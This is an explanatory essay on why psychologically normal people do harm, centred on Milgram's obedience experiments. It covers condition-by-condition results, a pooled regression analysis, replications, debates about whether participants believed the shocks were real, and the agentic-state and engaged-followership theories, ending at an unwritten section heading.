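# Why Good People Do Bad Things: Neural, Cognitive, Situational, Social and Cultural Explanations

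## What does it mean to explain wrongdoing at several levels?

Since the 1960s, many social psychologists have asked why people with no obvious defect of character harm others, cheat, or fail to help someone in need. The Second World War made the question urgent. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, began with the Nazi death camps, which could only have run as they did if very many people obeyed orders. His experiments at Yale University, Philip Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment of 1971 and the studies of bystanders that John Darley and Bibb Latané began in 1968 became the standard evidence that ordinary people can do serious wrong. Psychologists still disagree about what kind of cause explains such behaviour.

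One man's behaviour can be explained at several levels. Milgram gave him the pseudonym Fred Prozi in *The Perils of Obedience*. Prozi, who was about fifty and out of work, believed he was helping with a study of memory by giving another man, the "learner", an electric shock for each wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. After the 195-volt shock, the learner shouted to be let out and said his heart was bothering him. Prozi looked at the experimenter, who told him to continue. Prozi shook his head, patted the table, protested, and pressed the switch for 210 volts. He eventually reached the last switch on the board, 450 volts.

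Why did he press the switch for 210?

A neuroscientist would look for an explanation in his brain. In a talk reported by Inverse, the Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky gave a popular account in which a stressful setting can activate the amygdala, a region central to fear and aggression, while tiredness, hunger or pain weakens the frontal cortex, which would otherwise restrain the amygdala. This fits Prozi only in part. He was plainly under stress, but nothing he said sounds hostile, so a neural account of his act probably has to explain why a worried man carried on rather than why an angry man lashes out. Nobody recorded his brain activity, so any such account of his behavior is a guess.

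The evidence about Prozi's thinking is better, because he thought aloud. Just before the 195-volt shock, he refused to take responsibility and asked who would. The experimenter said that he himself was responsible. Prozi said "All right" and read out the next question. Milgram held that a person in this position comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. He called this condition the agentic state.

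The situation in the room also helps explain what Prozi did. The experimenter was there, meeting each protest with a stock reply, and Prozi could stop only by defying him to his face. When Milgram had the experimenter give his orders by telephone, only a third as many people went to 450 volts. When he let participants choose the shock themselves, the average was under 60 volts and 38 of 40 never went past 150. Prozi would very likely have stopped early too if the choice had been his.

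An explanation from group membership starts with whose side Prozi was on. He and the experimenter were working together on a piece of research, and the learner was holding it up by refusing to answer. Some psychologists consider this the main explanation. In their view, called engaged followership, people harm others when they identify with a leader and a cause they think worthwhile. The relationship to the victim matters too. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the results of nearly all of Milgram's experiments, including a little-known one in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. Only 3 of 20 people in that version continued to the end.

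Finally, Prozi lived in a society that trusted science. Another participant, a social worker whom Milgram called Morris Braverman, said afterwards that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it." When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 47.5 per cent of participants still went to the end, compared with 62.5 per cent at Yale. Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that reliably changed obedience, and the setting was not one of them. People may have trusted science in general and cared little about Yale's name, but the results would also fit if prestige mattered little.

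### Five levels and two other schemes

A level of explanation is the kind of cause an account cites. The five levels used above to explain the same press of the switch are brain processes, thinking, the immediate situation, group membership and culture. Thinking covers how a person perceives, reasons about and justifies an act. The immediate situation covers features of the circumstances that would put pressure on almost anyone. Group membership covers whom the person counts as "us" and the person's standing in that group. Culture covers the beliefs and norms that a whole society shares.

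The levels of explanation overlap. The grey technician's coat worn by Milgram's experimenter was part of the situation, but it could only impress someone who had already learned from their culture what such coats mean.

The scheme closest to this one is in Willem Doise's *Levels of explanation in the European Journal of Social Psychology* (1980), which distinguishes explanations based on processes within the individual, interactions between individuals in a given situation, the social positions people bring to that situation, and general beliefs and norms. Doise illustrated the last level with Milgram's participants, whose belief in the prestige of science helps to explain why they would torture an apparently stupid student.

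Doise sorted 142 published studies by the highest level of explanation each used. Interactions between individuals in a situation accounted for 46 per cent, processes inside the individual for 27 per cent, social position for 16 per cent, and general beliefs for about one in ten. To check that the categories were not arbitrary, he and a second judge independently classified 44 later articles. They agreed about the explanations 84 per cent of the time, so trained readers can usually tell the levels apart.

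Doise's list did not include a level for the brain. Doise and Valentim (2015), in *Levels of Analysis in Social Psychology*, added a neurological level and an "intersocietal" one for norms that tie societies together, such as universal human rights. The five-level list treats these norms as part of culture. Doise and Valentim did not think brain research would replace the older explanations, and they pointed out that early imaging studies took their hypotheses from existing social psychology. The remaining difference between the two lists is that Doise's social positions are largely a matter of status and category, whereas group membership also covers a person's attachment to one side, which may form within an hour.

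Sapolsky sorts the causes of behaviour by how long before the act they operate. According to Wellcome Collection's summary of his book *Behave*, he begins with the nervous system at the moment of the act. He then asks what sight, sound or smell set it off, which hormones had been at work over the previous hours and days, and how the brain had changed over the previous months. He continues back through adolescence, childhood, life in the womb and genes to the culture of the person's group, the ecology that formed that culture, and evolution. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Robert Sapolsky on Why We Behave the Way We Do*, he insisted that all of these influence how people act.

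For Prozi, this would mean the learner's shout a moment earlier, how Prozi had slept, what his parents and teachers had taught him about obedience, and the long history of respect for authority behind those lessons. The scheme handles upbringing well, whereas the five levels split it between thinking and culture. It handles group loyalty less well, because loyalty acts both in the moment and over centuries, and Sapolsky discusses "us versus them" and obedience in separate chapters after the chronological ones. Sorting by kind of cause is also more practical for studying wrongdoing. An experimenter can send the authority out of the room or replace the stranger with a friend and watch what happens, but cannot change a participant's adolescence.

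### Who counts as good

"Good people" can mean at least three things, and whether good people do bad things depends on which one is meant.

If "good" only means psychologically normal, then good people clearly do bad things. Milgram's first forty participants included postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, and 26 of them went to 450 volts. Psychiatrists had told him to expect only a pathological fringe of about one person in a thousand to go that far, but two thirds of a mixed sample cannot be a fringe. A taste for cruelty was also rare, since only 2 of 40 participants went past 150 volts when they chose the shocks themselves. But being psychologically normal isn't enough to make someone good, because many thieves and bullies have no disorder.

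"Good" may also mean holding decent values. Good people in this sense also do bad things, but showing this takes more evidence, because one has to show that the person accepted the rule while breaking it. Milgram thought that many of his participants were "often acting against their own values". Prozi's protests are good evidence of this because he made them during the act, when they did nothing for his reputation. Braverman's remark in the interview afterwards, "I'm a nice person, I think", is weaker evidence, because most people would like to believe that about themselves. Some participants showed no sign of conflict. Bruno Batta, a welder, forced the learner's hand onto the shock plate, told him to answer and get it over with, and at 450 volts politely asked the experimenter what came next. Milgram thought Batta was proud of doing a job properly. It is hard to tell from this whether he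 had set aside the rule against hurting people or had never felt bound by it.

Psychologists combine these two senses when they study ordinary wrongdoing, which is harm, dishonesty or failure to help by people who have no relevant disorder and accept the moral rule they break. Prozi is a clear case and Batta is a doubtful one.

In the most demanding sense, good people reliably act on their decent values. By this definition they almost never do bad things, and the interesting question is how many such people there are. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, calmly stopped at 210 volts, saying she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the learner. She may have been good in this sense, but a single refusal cannot establish it, and whether such reliable character exists is a separate dispute.

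### Terms from the laboratory

Experimental conditions are versions of a procedure that researchers compare, ideally differing in a single respect. In Milgram's experiments, the obedience rate, the share of participants who went on to the last switch, varied widely between conditions. It was 1 in 40 when participants set the shock level themselves and 37 in 40 when they only read out the questions while someone else pressed the switches. Across the 21 conditions and 740 people that Haslam and colleagues could combine, it was 43.6 per cent. The familiar "two thirds" figure applies only to a few versions of the experiment.

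Random assignment means that chance decides who goes into which condition. ReligionLink recounts that in the Stanford prison experiment, Zimbardo's team gave students psychological tests, found no mental problems, and randomly assigned them to play guards or prisoners. This means that cruel men could not have chosen to be guards, although in a small sample chance can still put more cruel men in one group. Milgram's participants also drew lots for the parts of teacher and learner, but the draw was rigged, since both slips said "Teacher". Milgram also ran his conditions one after another between August 1961 and May 1962, so comparisons between them assume that the people who came in the summer were much like those who came in the spring.

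The man who drew the other slip was a confederate, someone who works for the researcher while posing as a participant. He was a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part.

An effect size measures how strongly two things are related, not how confident one can be that they are related at all. A common measure is the correlation r, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 or −1 when the relation is perfect. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) give everyday comparisons, such as an r of about .11 for antihistamines and relief from a runny nose and .44 for height and weight among American adults. The average published effect in social psychology is about .21. Funder and Ozer also recommend picturing r with two groups of 100 people, one of which gets a treatment, where half of all 200 do well. The number who do well in the treated group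 is then 50 + 100r/2. If r is .40, 70 people do well in the treated group and 30 in the other. If r is .10, the numbers are 55 and 45.

Replication means testing the same claim again with new evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these papers, 49.3 per cent held up, and the median effect shrank from r = .25 to r = .10. The papers are too recent to include Milgram's, but much of the experimental work on dishonesty comes from those years, so a striking result from a single study of that time deserves less confidence.

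Demand characteristics are the cues in an experiment that tell participants what the researcher hopes to find. In the classic paper on the idea, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) described asking some acquaintances to do him a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They asked, "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment got the same instruction and asked, "Where?" Orne argued that people in a laboratory want to be good subjects and will try to work out the study's purpose and help it succeed. The average distortion seems to be modest. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied such cues. The cues shifted answers towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly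 r = .10. But the shift varied widely between results, so we can't infer from the average how much such cues distorted any particular experiment. In Milgram's experiment, for instance, anyone who guessed that the shocks were fake did nothing cruel by pressing the switch.

Orne's push-up example complicates the division into five levels, because the same deference to science that spoils an experiment's measurements may be a real cultural cause of obedience outside the laboratory.

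### Apples and barrels

Public arguments about wrongdoing usually consider only two levels of explanation, the person and the situation. When photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq came out in 2004, some people blamed a few "bad apples" on the night shift. Zimbardo replied that the problem was a "bad barrel", meaning circumstances that would have led other ordinary soldiers to do much the same.

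Neither character nor situation explains wrongdoing well by itself. In Milgram's 1963 report, 26 people obeyed to the end and 14 stopped in the same condition, so the situation cannot be the whole explanation. But among people from the same city, the share who went to 450 volts ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40 depending on the condition, and it is not credible that their characters differed that much between conditions. Funder and Ozer calculated that the effect of the situation on behaviour in Milgram's experiments and the classic bystander studies was between r = .36 and r = .42. That is about the same size as the effect of traits, which critics of personality research had long considered weak because traits rarely predict behaviour better than about .40.

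"Barrel" also lumps together things that call for different remedies, such as an experimenter standing over you, a sense of being on his side, and a society's trust in science. Zimbardo himself looked beyond the barrel and put a large share of the blame on the leaders who design and run abusive systems, including himself. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, which draws on more than thirty years of research into unethical decisions at work, considers features of the moral issue itself as well as those of the person and the organisation.

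The term "bad apple" also confuses what happens in a person's mind with that person's disposition, or lasting tendencies. Prozi handed over responsibility to the experimenter in his own mind, so a two-way scheme attributes it to the apple, yet nearly everyone may do the same under orders. By a bad apple, people mean someone with a bad disposition, and dispositions do not form a separate level among the five. A lasting readiness to defer might come from a person's brain, habits of thought, loyalties or upbringing. Calling Prozi a bad apple implies that he would have behaved badly elsewhere too, and we cannot know that from one evening in a laboratory.

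## What made Milgram's participants continue or stop?

Milgram designed his procedure so that he could change one feature, repeat it with new participants, usually forty, and count how many went to 450 volts.

### The procedure

For the first published version, Milgram used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit men aged 20 to 50 for what he said was a study of memory and learning. He paid each man $4.50 and said the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards. The experimenter, played by a stern 31-year-old biology teacher, said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. After the rigged draw, the learner went into the next room, where the participant saw him strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent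 tissue damage."

The participant sat at a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. Labels above the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two were marked only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock from a battery inside the machine. Then he read out a list of word pairs and tested the learner by giving the first word of a pair with four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing a button, which lit a number on top of the generator. For each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one step for the next mistake. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one, so the voltage climbed quickly.

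The learner's protests differed between versions. In the 1963 report he made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded once more at 315 volts and was not heard again. In the voice-feedback version, which most textbooks describe, the learner complained aloud, and at 150 volts he shouted to be let out and refused to go on. In some later versions he also mentioned heart trouble before the session.

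If the participant hesitated, the experimenter said "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said that the experiment required the participant to continue, then that continuing was "absolutely essential", and finally that the participant had "no other choice". The next time the participant hesitated, the experimenter started again from the first prompt. The session ended when the participant still refused after the fourth prompt or had pressed the 450-volt switch. The learner then came in, unhurt, for a friendly reconciliation.

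Participants and the experimenter often departed from Milgram's procedure. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 session tapes. Each shock was supposed to involve five steps: reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the switch and reading out the correct answer. Nobody who went to 450 volts did all five every time. These participants broke the routine in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, while those who eventually quit broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs. The experimenter often went beyond the four prompts Milgram had scripted. On one tape quoted by the Open University, a participant about to give 420 volts wondered aloud whether the learner was all right. The experimenter replied "Please continue", although Milgram had written a reassuring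 reply for questions about injury.

### Why both 65 and 62.5 per cent?

In the version of Milgram's experiment reported in 1963, in which the learner pounded on the wall, 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) continued to the end. The heart-trouble version produced the same result. In the voice-feedback version, which people usually have in mind, the figure was 25 of 40, or 62.5 per cent.

Writers often mix up the versions of Milgram's experiment. Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* reports that 65 per cent of participants continued to the end when the learner demanded his release at 150 volts. For the voice-feedback version, *Culture of Shock*, by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam in Scientific American, gives the figure as 26 of 40. Nick Haslam and colleagues checked Milgram's handwritten data sheets and found that it was 25.

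A difference of one man in forty hardly matters, because chance alone could move the figure much further. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.077 for p = 0.625 and n = 40. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 15 percentage points, so the data from the voice-feedback version are consistent with any underlying rate between roughly 47 and 78 per cent.

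Obedience could vary considerably between runs of the same version of the experiment. When Milgram repeated the heart-trouble version at Yale with different actors as learner and experimenter, the number of participants who obeyed fell from 26 of 40 to 20. Nineteen obeyed when he used the same script in a dingy office in Bridgeport, one fewer than in the second Yale run.

These are the counts for eleven of the 23 conditions:

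| What happened in the session | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch; the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner pounded on the wall and was otherwise silent | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner also mentioned heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner protested aloud from the next room (voice feedback) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Heart trouble again, with different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% |
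| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate (touch) | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left and was available by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Participants were clearly less likely to continue when they were physically closer to the learner. Of the 40 participants in each condition, 25 continued to the maximum shock when the learner was in the next room, 16 when he was in the same room, and 12 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate as he protested.

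Percentages understate some of the differences, so statisticians often compare odds, the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. With voice feedback, 25 participants went to the end and 15 did not, so the odds were 1.67. With two defiant peers, the odds were 4 to 36, or 0.11. The odds ratio is 15, but the samples are small, so this figure is uncertain too. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/25 + 1/15 + 1/4 + 1/36), about 0.62, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to about 50. Even a ratio of 4 would mean that watching two people refuse made a large difference.

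Peers who encouraged obedience had far less effect. When two confederates urged the participant to obey, 29 of 40 participants went to the end, four more than with voice feedback alone. Most people were already obeying, so the number had less room to rise.

### Putting 21 conditions together

Milgram mostly compared one condition with another. Haslam and colleagues instead pooled 21 conditions with 740 participants, of whom 323 (43.6 per cent) continued to 450 volts. They left out two conditions in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop, because continuing would have meant disobeying him. The pooled rate depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, so it does not estimate how obedient people are in general. It would be lower if he had run more versions like the one in which participants chose the shock level.

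They described each condition with 14 codes. Most are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the experimenter was in the room or whether the learner was a friend. The exception is closeness, which has four steps, from a silent learner next door to the touch of a hand. They then fitted a logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds is a sum of weights, one for each feature present:

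log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of going to the end, each x records whether a feature was present, and each b is that feature's weight. Adding a feature multiplies the odds by e to the power b. The weight for defiant peers was −2.49, so in the model, adding them divides the odds by about 12 (e to the power 2.49) when other features stay the same. That is close to the 15 calculated by hand.

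Eight factors had a statistically reliable effect:

| Feature | Effect on the odds of going to 450 volts | Conditions with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the participant to raise the shock | divided by 16 | 3 |
| Other teachers refused | divided by 12 | 1 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | divided by 8 | 1 |
| Two experimenters disagreed | divided by 7 | 1 |
| Experimenter was away | divided by 3 | 4 |
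| Learner was closer | lower the closer he was | four steps |
| Someone else pressed the switch | multiplied by 9 | 1 |
| A supposed fellow participant gave the instructions | multiplied by 4 | 2 |

The other six coded factors made no reliable difference. They were the learner's heart trouble, his insistence beforehand that he could leave when he wanted, the participant's sex, peer pressure to obey, the number of experimenters, and the move to Bridgeport. Milgram ran only one condition with women, and 26 of 40 went to the end, the same number as in his first group of men.

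The last row of the table is strange because it implies that people obeyed a fellow volunteer more readily than a scientist. In the raw figures, they obeyed the scientist slightly more, by 44 to 38 per cent. Both conditions with a volunteer in charge also removed the experimenter, and in one of them nobody gave explicit orders. The model predicts very low obedience in these conditions, so when 11 of 20 people obeyed in the condition with explicit orders, it attributed the surplus to the volunteer. Haslam and colleagues suspected this too, and the result is best ignored.

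The third column shows a more general weakness. Four of the eight factors rest on a single condition each, so each of those estimates also includes the effects of anything else unusual about its condition. For example, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* reports that participants in the friend-or-relative version brought a friend, and that Milgram's team secretly told the friend what the study was really about and quickly trained him to react to the shocks. The learner was therefore an amateur as well as a friend, unlike the practised accountant of the main experiments. Nobody would expect a friend's cries to be easier to ignore, so friendship is still the most likely reason for the drop in obedience, but how much of the drop it explains is unknown.

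The codes also leave out what participants thought was happening and what the experimenter said when he strayed from the script. The model accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in who went to the end, on a measure where 100 would be perfect prediction. Features on the experimenter's side and the learner's side contributed about equally. An account of Milgram's results that mentions only authority therefore misses about half of what the conditions changed.

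### The first demand to be let out

In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer (2008) combined eight of the experiments and found that in every one, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Experiments in which more people stopped at 150 volts had lower obedience overall, but refusals at other voltages were not related to the overall rate in this way. People also did not stop more as the learner's cries of pain grew worse.

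Packer inferred that those who stopped thought the learner had a right to end his part in the experiment, and that this right outranked the experimenter's orders. The 1963 version fits this fairly well, since the learner did nothing at 150 volts and nobody stopped before 300. The learner first pounded on the wall after the 300-volt shock, and five of the 14 people who refused did so immediately afterward, more than at any other point. One man who refused said, "I'm sorry I can't do that to a man."

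If the learner's right to leave mattered to participants, more of them should have stopped when it was stated at the outset. In one of Milgram's conditions, the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 25 with voice feedback. The difference was in the expected direction, but it was not statistically reliable in the synthesis. And all 25 participants who went to the end with voice feedback had heard the learner ask to be let out.

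### Later replications

Packer's finding let researchers repeat the experiment without putting people through all of it. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, followed the heart-trouble script with 70 adults but stopped every session once he knew whether the participant would go on after the 150-volt protest. In Milgram's version, 33 of 40 had gone on at that point, and 26 of those 33, or 79 per cent, had continued to the end. Burger screened out people the experience might harm, told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep the money, and had a clinical psychologist play the experimenter. Even so, 70 per cent were ready to go on, against Milgram's 82.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

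If 79 per cent of Burger's willing participants would also have finished, about 55 per cent of the whole group would have reached 450 volts, but this estimate extrapolates across half a century. Elms (2016), who had assisted Milgram in summer 1961, objected in *Obedience Lite* that Burger had removed much of the stress that made the original results interesting. Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) quotes his warning against comparing a 150-volt rate directly with a 450-volt one. He still thought the shorter procedure was useful for comparing situations.

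Unlike Milgram, Burger found that participants who saw a confederate refuse continued about as often as those who did not. Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram"*, pointed out that Burger and Milgram had staged the refusal differently, so the result does not overturn Milgram's. But it suggests that the effect of a defiant peer depends on how the defiance happens, and Milgram's figure of 4 of 40 comes from a single condition with two peers.

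Doliński and colleagues (2017) used Burger's shortened procedure in Poland to test whether people would be more reluctant to shock a woman. Ninety per cent of participants pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Withdrawals were three times as common when the learner was female, but, as Uzelac and Yang explain, so few people withdrew that the difference could easily have been due to chance. When nearly everyone obeys, researchers have little chance of detecting anything that increases obedience, and they need many more participants to detect what reduces it.

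In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski had half of their 80 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him. Of these, 31 of 40 reached 150 volts, compared with 36 of 40 who only tested him. The odds ratio was 2.61, with an interval from 0.73 to 9.32, so the teaching may not have affected how many got that far. The experimenter did have to prompt those who had taught him significantly more often. For ethical reasons, the researchers removed the learner's final cry to be let out, the point at which Milgram's participants were most likely to stop. Because of this change, the difference between the 90 per cent who continued in their testing-only group and the 70 per cent in Burger's study isn't evidence that Poles are more obedient.

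In the newest replication, *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication of the Milgram experiment*, Petrova (2026) reports that participants followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

These rates mean much less if participants saw through the set-up. Milgram wrote in 1963 that no participant had suspected the shock generator was fake, but elsewhere in the same paper he said more cautiously that participants were convinced "with few exceptions". Participants later rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a scale up to 14.

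Milgram's files contain an unpublished analysis in which his assistant Taketo Murata compared participants who fully believed the learner was in pain with those who did not. In 18 of 23 variations, the full believers gave lower shocks on average, according to *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020). If belief made no difference, they would do so in at least 18 variations only about once in 190 tries. Perry and colleagues concluded that scepticism had inflated obedience. An earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions similarly found that most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they had believed the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

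A problem with both pieces of evidence is that participants described their beliefs after they had acted. Someone who has just gone to 450 volts has a strong reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real, and someone who refused has a reason to remember being sure they were. The analysis also groups people who were nearly certain that the shocks were real with people who thought the experiment was a sham.

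Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris re-examined Milgram's data and defended his interpretation in *True believers* (2024) and in a Scientific American article for general readers, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They argue that the great majority of participants said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would be so upset by shocks they knew were fake. In the 1963 experiment, 14 of 40 men had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to stop one session because a man's laughter had become a violent seizure. Niemi and her colleagues count 20 replications around the world, some of which did not use shocks. In one, participants obeyed instructions to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed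 a test.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because it can be true both that full believers gave somewhat lower shocks in most conditions and that most obedient participants were believers. The participants' distress is strong evidence against the idea that most of them knew it was an act, though someone who was only half convinced might sweat too. Doubt probably raised the obedience rate, but questionnaires filled in afterwards can't show by how much. It may also have distorted comparisons between conditions, since Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously.

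Doubting that the shocks were real doesn't fully excuse anyone either. A participant who thought they were probably fake, but still pressed the last switch after the man in the next room had gone silent, accepted some chance of seriously injuring him.

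## Were Milgram's participants obeying, believing in a cause, or trapped?

Psychologists agree that many of Milgram's participants went on to 450 volts but disagree about why. The answer affects whether these people are examples of ordinary wrongdoing. Milgram thought they kept their moral standards but handed responsibility for the act to the experimenter. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think those who went on believed in the research and considered it right to continue. If so, many participants were not breaking a moral rule they accepted, because they thought something more important outweighed it. Other researchers think participants were confused about what was happening, or under a pressure they barely noticed, and went on because they could not find a way out. Someone trapped like this does what he believes is wrong but has a partial excuse.

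### The agentic state

Milgram suggested several explanations in 1963 and settled on the agentic state only in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*. He held that a person in this state gives up responsibility for the act and concentrates on carrying out the authority's wishes well.

If people in the agentic state lose sight of the victim, they should be fairly calm. Reicher and Haslam (2013), in *Towards a 'Science of Movement'*, objected that Milgram's participants were torn between the experimenter and the learner. The trembling and nervous laughter that Milgram recorded would be odd in people who had stopped thinking about the learner. Milgram answered in the book that strain showed the agentic state was incomplete. That may be true, but if both calm and distressed people count as being in the agentic state, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

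Some participants also tried to help the learner in secret, by reading the right answer with more emphasis or keeping the shocks short. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues measured this in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018). Forty male students in London sat opposite a computer-generated learner, read him a cue word and four possible answers, and gave him a stronger virtual shock for each mistake. Twenty other men read the same words in the same virtual room without a learner. The researchers needed this comparison because the correct answer appeared in capitals, which might make anyone read it louder. The men facing the learner emphasised the correct answer more, as if to give it away, and took longer to press the button for the last shocks.

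The researchers called these findings a refutation of the agentic state. The findings are evidence against the idea that people obey because they no longer notice the victim. However, all the participants knew the learner was an animation, and the comparison group was about five years older and took part later.

Milgram's claim about responsibility holds up better. Prozi carried on once the experimenter had accepted responsibility, though he was still worried about the learner. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011), whose study Uzelac and Yang describe, found that people who resisted during Burger's replication were more likely to speak of being responsible themselves, but someone who has decided to stop has a good reason to talk that way. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) point out a harder problem for Milgram in *Shock Treatment*. Obedience varied enormously between his conditions, and differences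 in how far they encouraged people to give up responsibility do not explain why.

### Engaged followership

Reicher and Haslam think that, in the conflict between the experimenter and the learner, a participant listened to whichever he identified with more. A participant who saw himself as helping with science would accept the experimenter's right to decide what should happen, while one who saw himself as an ordinary member of the public, like the learner, would accept the learner's. Haslam and Reicher make the strongest form of this claim in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), where they argue that people who do evil under authority act "out of belief not by nature, out of choice not by necessity".

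Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, tested the idea on Milgram's results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, they described 15 of his conditions to 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students who had not yet learned about the studies. The raters estimated how strongly each condition would make a participant identify with the experimenter and the scientific community, and how strongly with the learner and the general community. Obedience was higher in conditions that raters thought would encourage identification with the experimenter, and lower in those they thought would encourage identification with the learner. Obedience was most closely related to the difference between the two ratings.

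This evidence is weaker than it looks. Academic social psychologists would already have known roughly what Milgram found. The students did not, but a student who reads that the experimenter leaves the room may guess that people would obey him less and adjust the rating to fit. The ratings also describe conditions rather than individual participants, so they cannot show that men who identified more with the experimenter went further than others in the same condition. Other theories also predict much the same ranking of conditions. For example, someone who felt trapped would also find it easier to stop when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone.

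The telephone condition is awkward for engaged followership. The scientific cause was the same when the experimenter left the room, but far fewer people went to the end. Milgram also reported that several people in this condition secretly gave weaker shocks than they were supposed to, which people who believed in the experiment would have little reason to do. Reicher and Haslam would reply that sitting with the experimenter made participants feel part of his team. That is plausible, but it would mean that participants identified with him at least as much as with science. Obedience in the Bridgeport office was almost the same as in the second Yale run, so it gives engaged followership little support. Haslam and Reicher counted it as lower, and argued that this was because an office inspires less identification with science than Yale does.

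Milgram's care in setting up the experiment fits their account better, because it would have been unnecessary if people automatically obeyed anyone in charge. He told participants that there had been almost no "truly scientific" studies of punishment and learning in humans. He turned down his assistant Alan Elms for the part of the experimenter because Elms lacked authority, and chose a learner who seemed "mild and submissive".

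Several experiments have since tested the idea on individuals. Haslam, Reicher and Millard had 14 professional actors develop characters with a film director and then take part, in character, in a reconstruction of Milgram's procedure. The actors knew only that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment. Afterwards they rated how far they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The more they identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, the higher the shocks they gave (r = .56), but with only 14 people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .04 to .84. Taken separately, identification with the learner significantly predicted shock level (r = −.59), but identification with the experimenter did not (r = .36). So sympathy for the learner may have mattered more than belief in the cause.

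In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar had an experimenter order participants to give another person real but mild shocks. Participants who identified strongly with the experimenter disobeyed about as often as those who did not. Le and Caspar list several earlier studies with real shocks that also failed to find a link between identification and obedience, including one in which a simple correlation disappeared once the analysis included other predictors. A defender of engaged followership could answer that the theory concerns the balance between identification with the experimenter and with the learner, not identification with the experimenter alone. The shocks were also much milder than the ones Milgram's participants thought they were giving. Even so, these studies are the nearest anyone has come to a direct test with a real victim,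 and they give little support to the idea that attachment to the authority decides who obeys.

Other results are more favourable to engaged followership. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings*, reports that people were more willing to follow instructions they thought would advance a "hard" science such as neuroscience than a "soft" one such as social science. In the virtual reality study, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues asked half of the students to list good things about science and the other half to list good things about being a student. Only two of the six who quit early were in the science group, but that group also gave the learner more help and hesitated longer before the last shocks. If identifying with science makes people care more about the learner, it cannot simply mean siding with the experimenter against him.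 The researchers did not claim their results as support for engaged followership.

### "You have no other choice"

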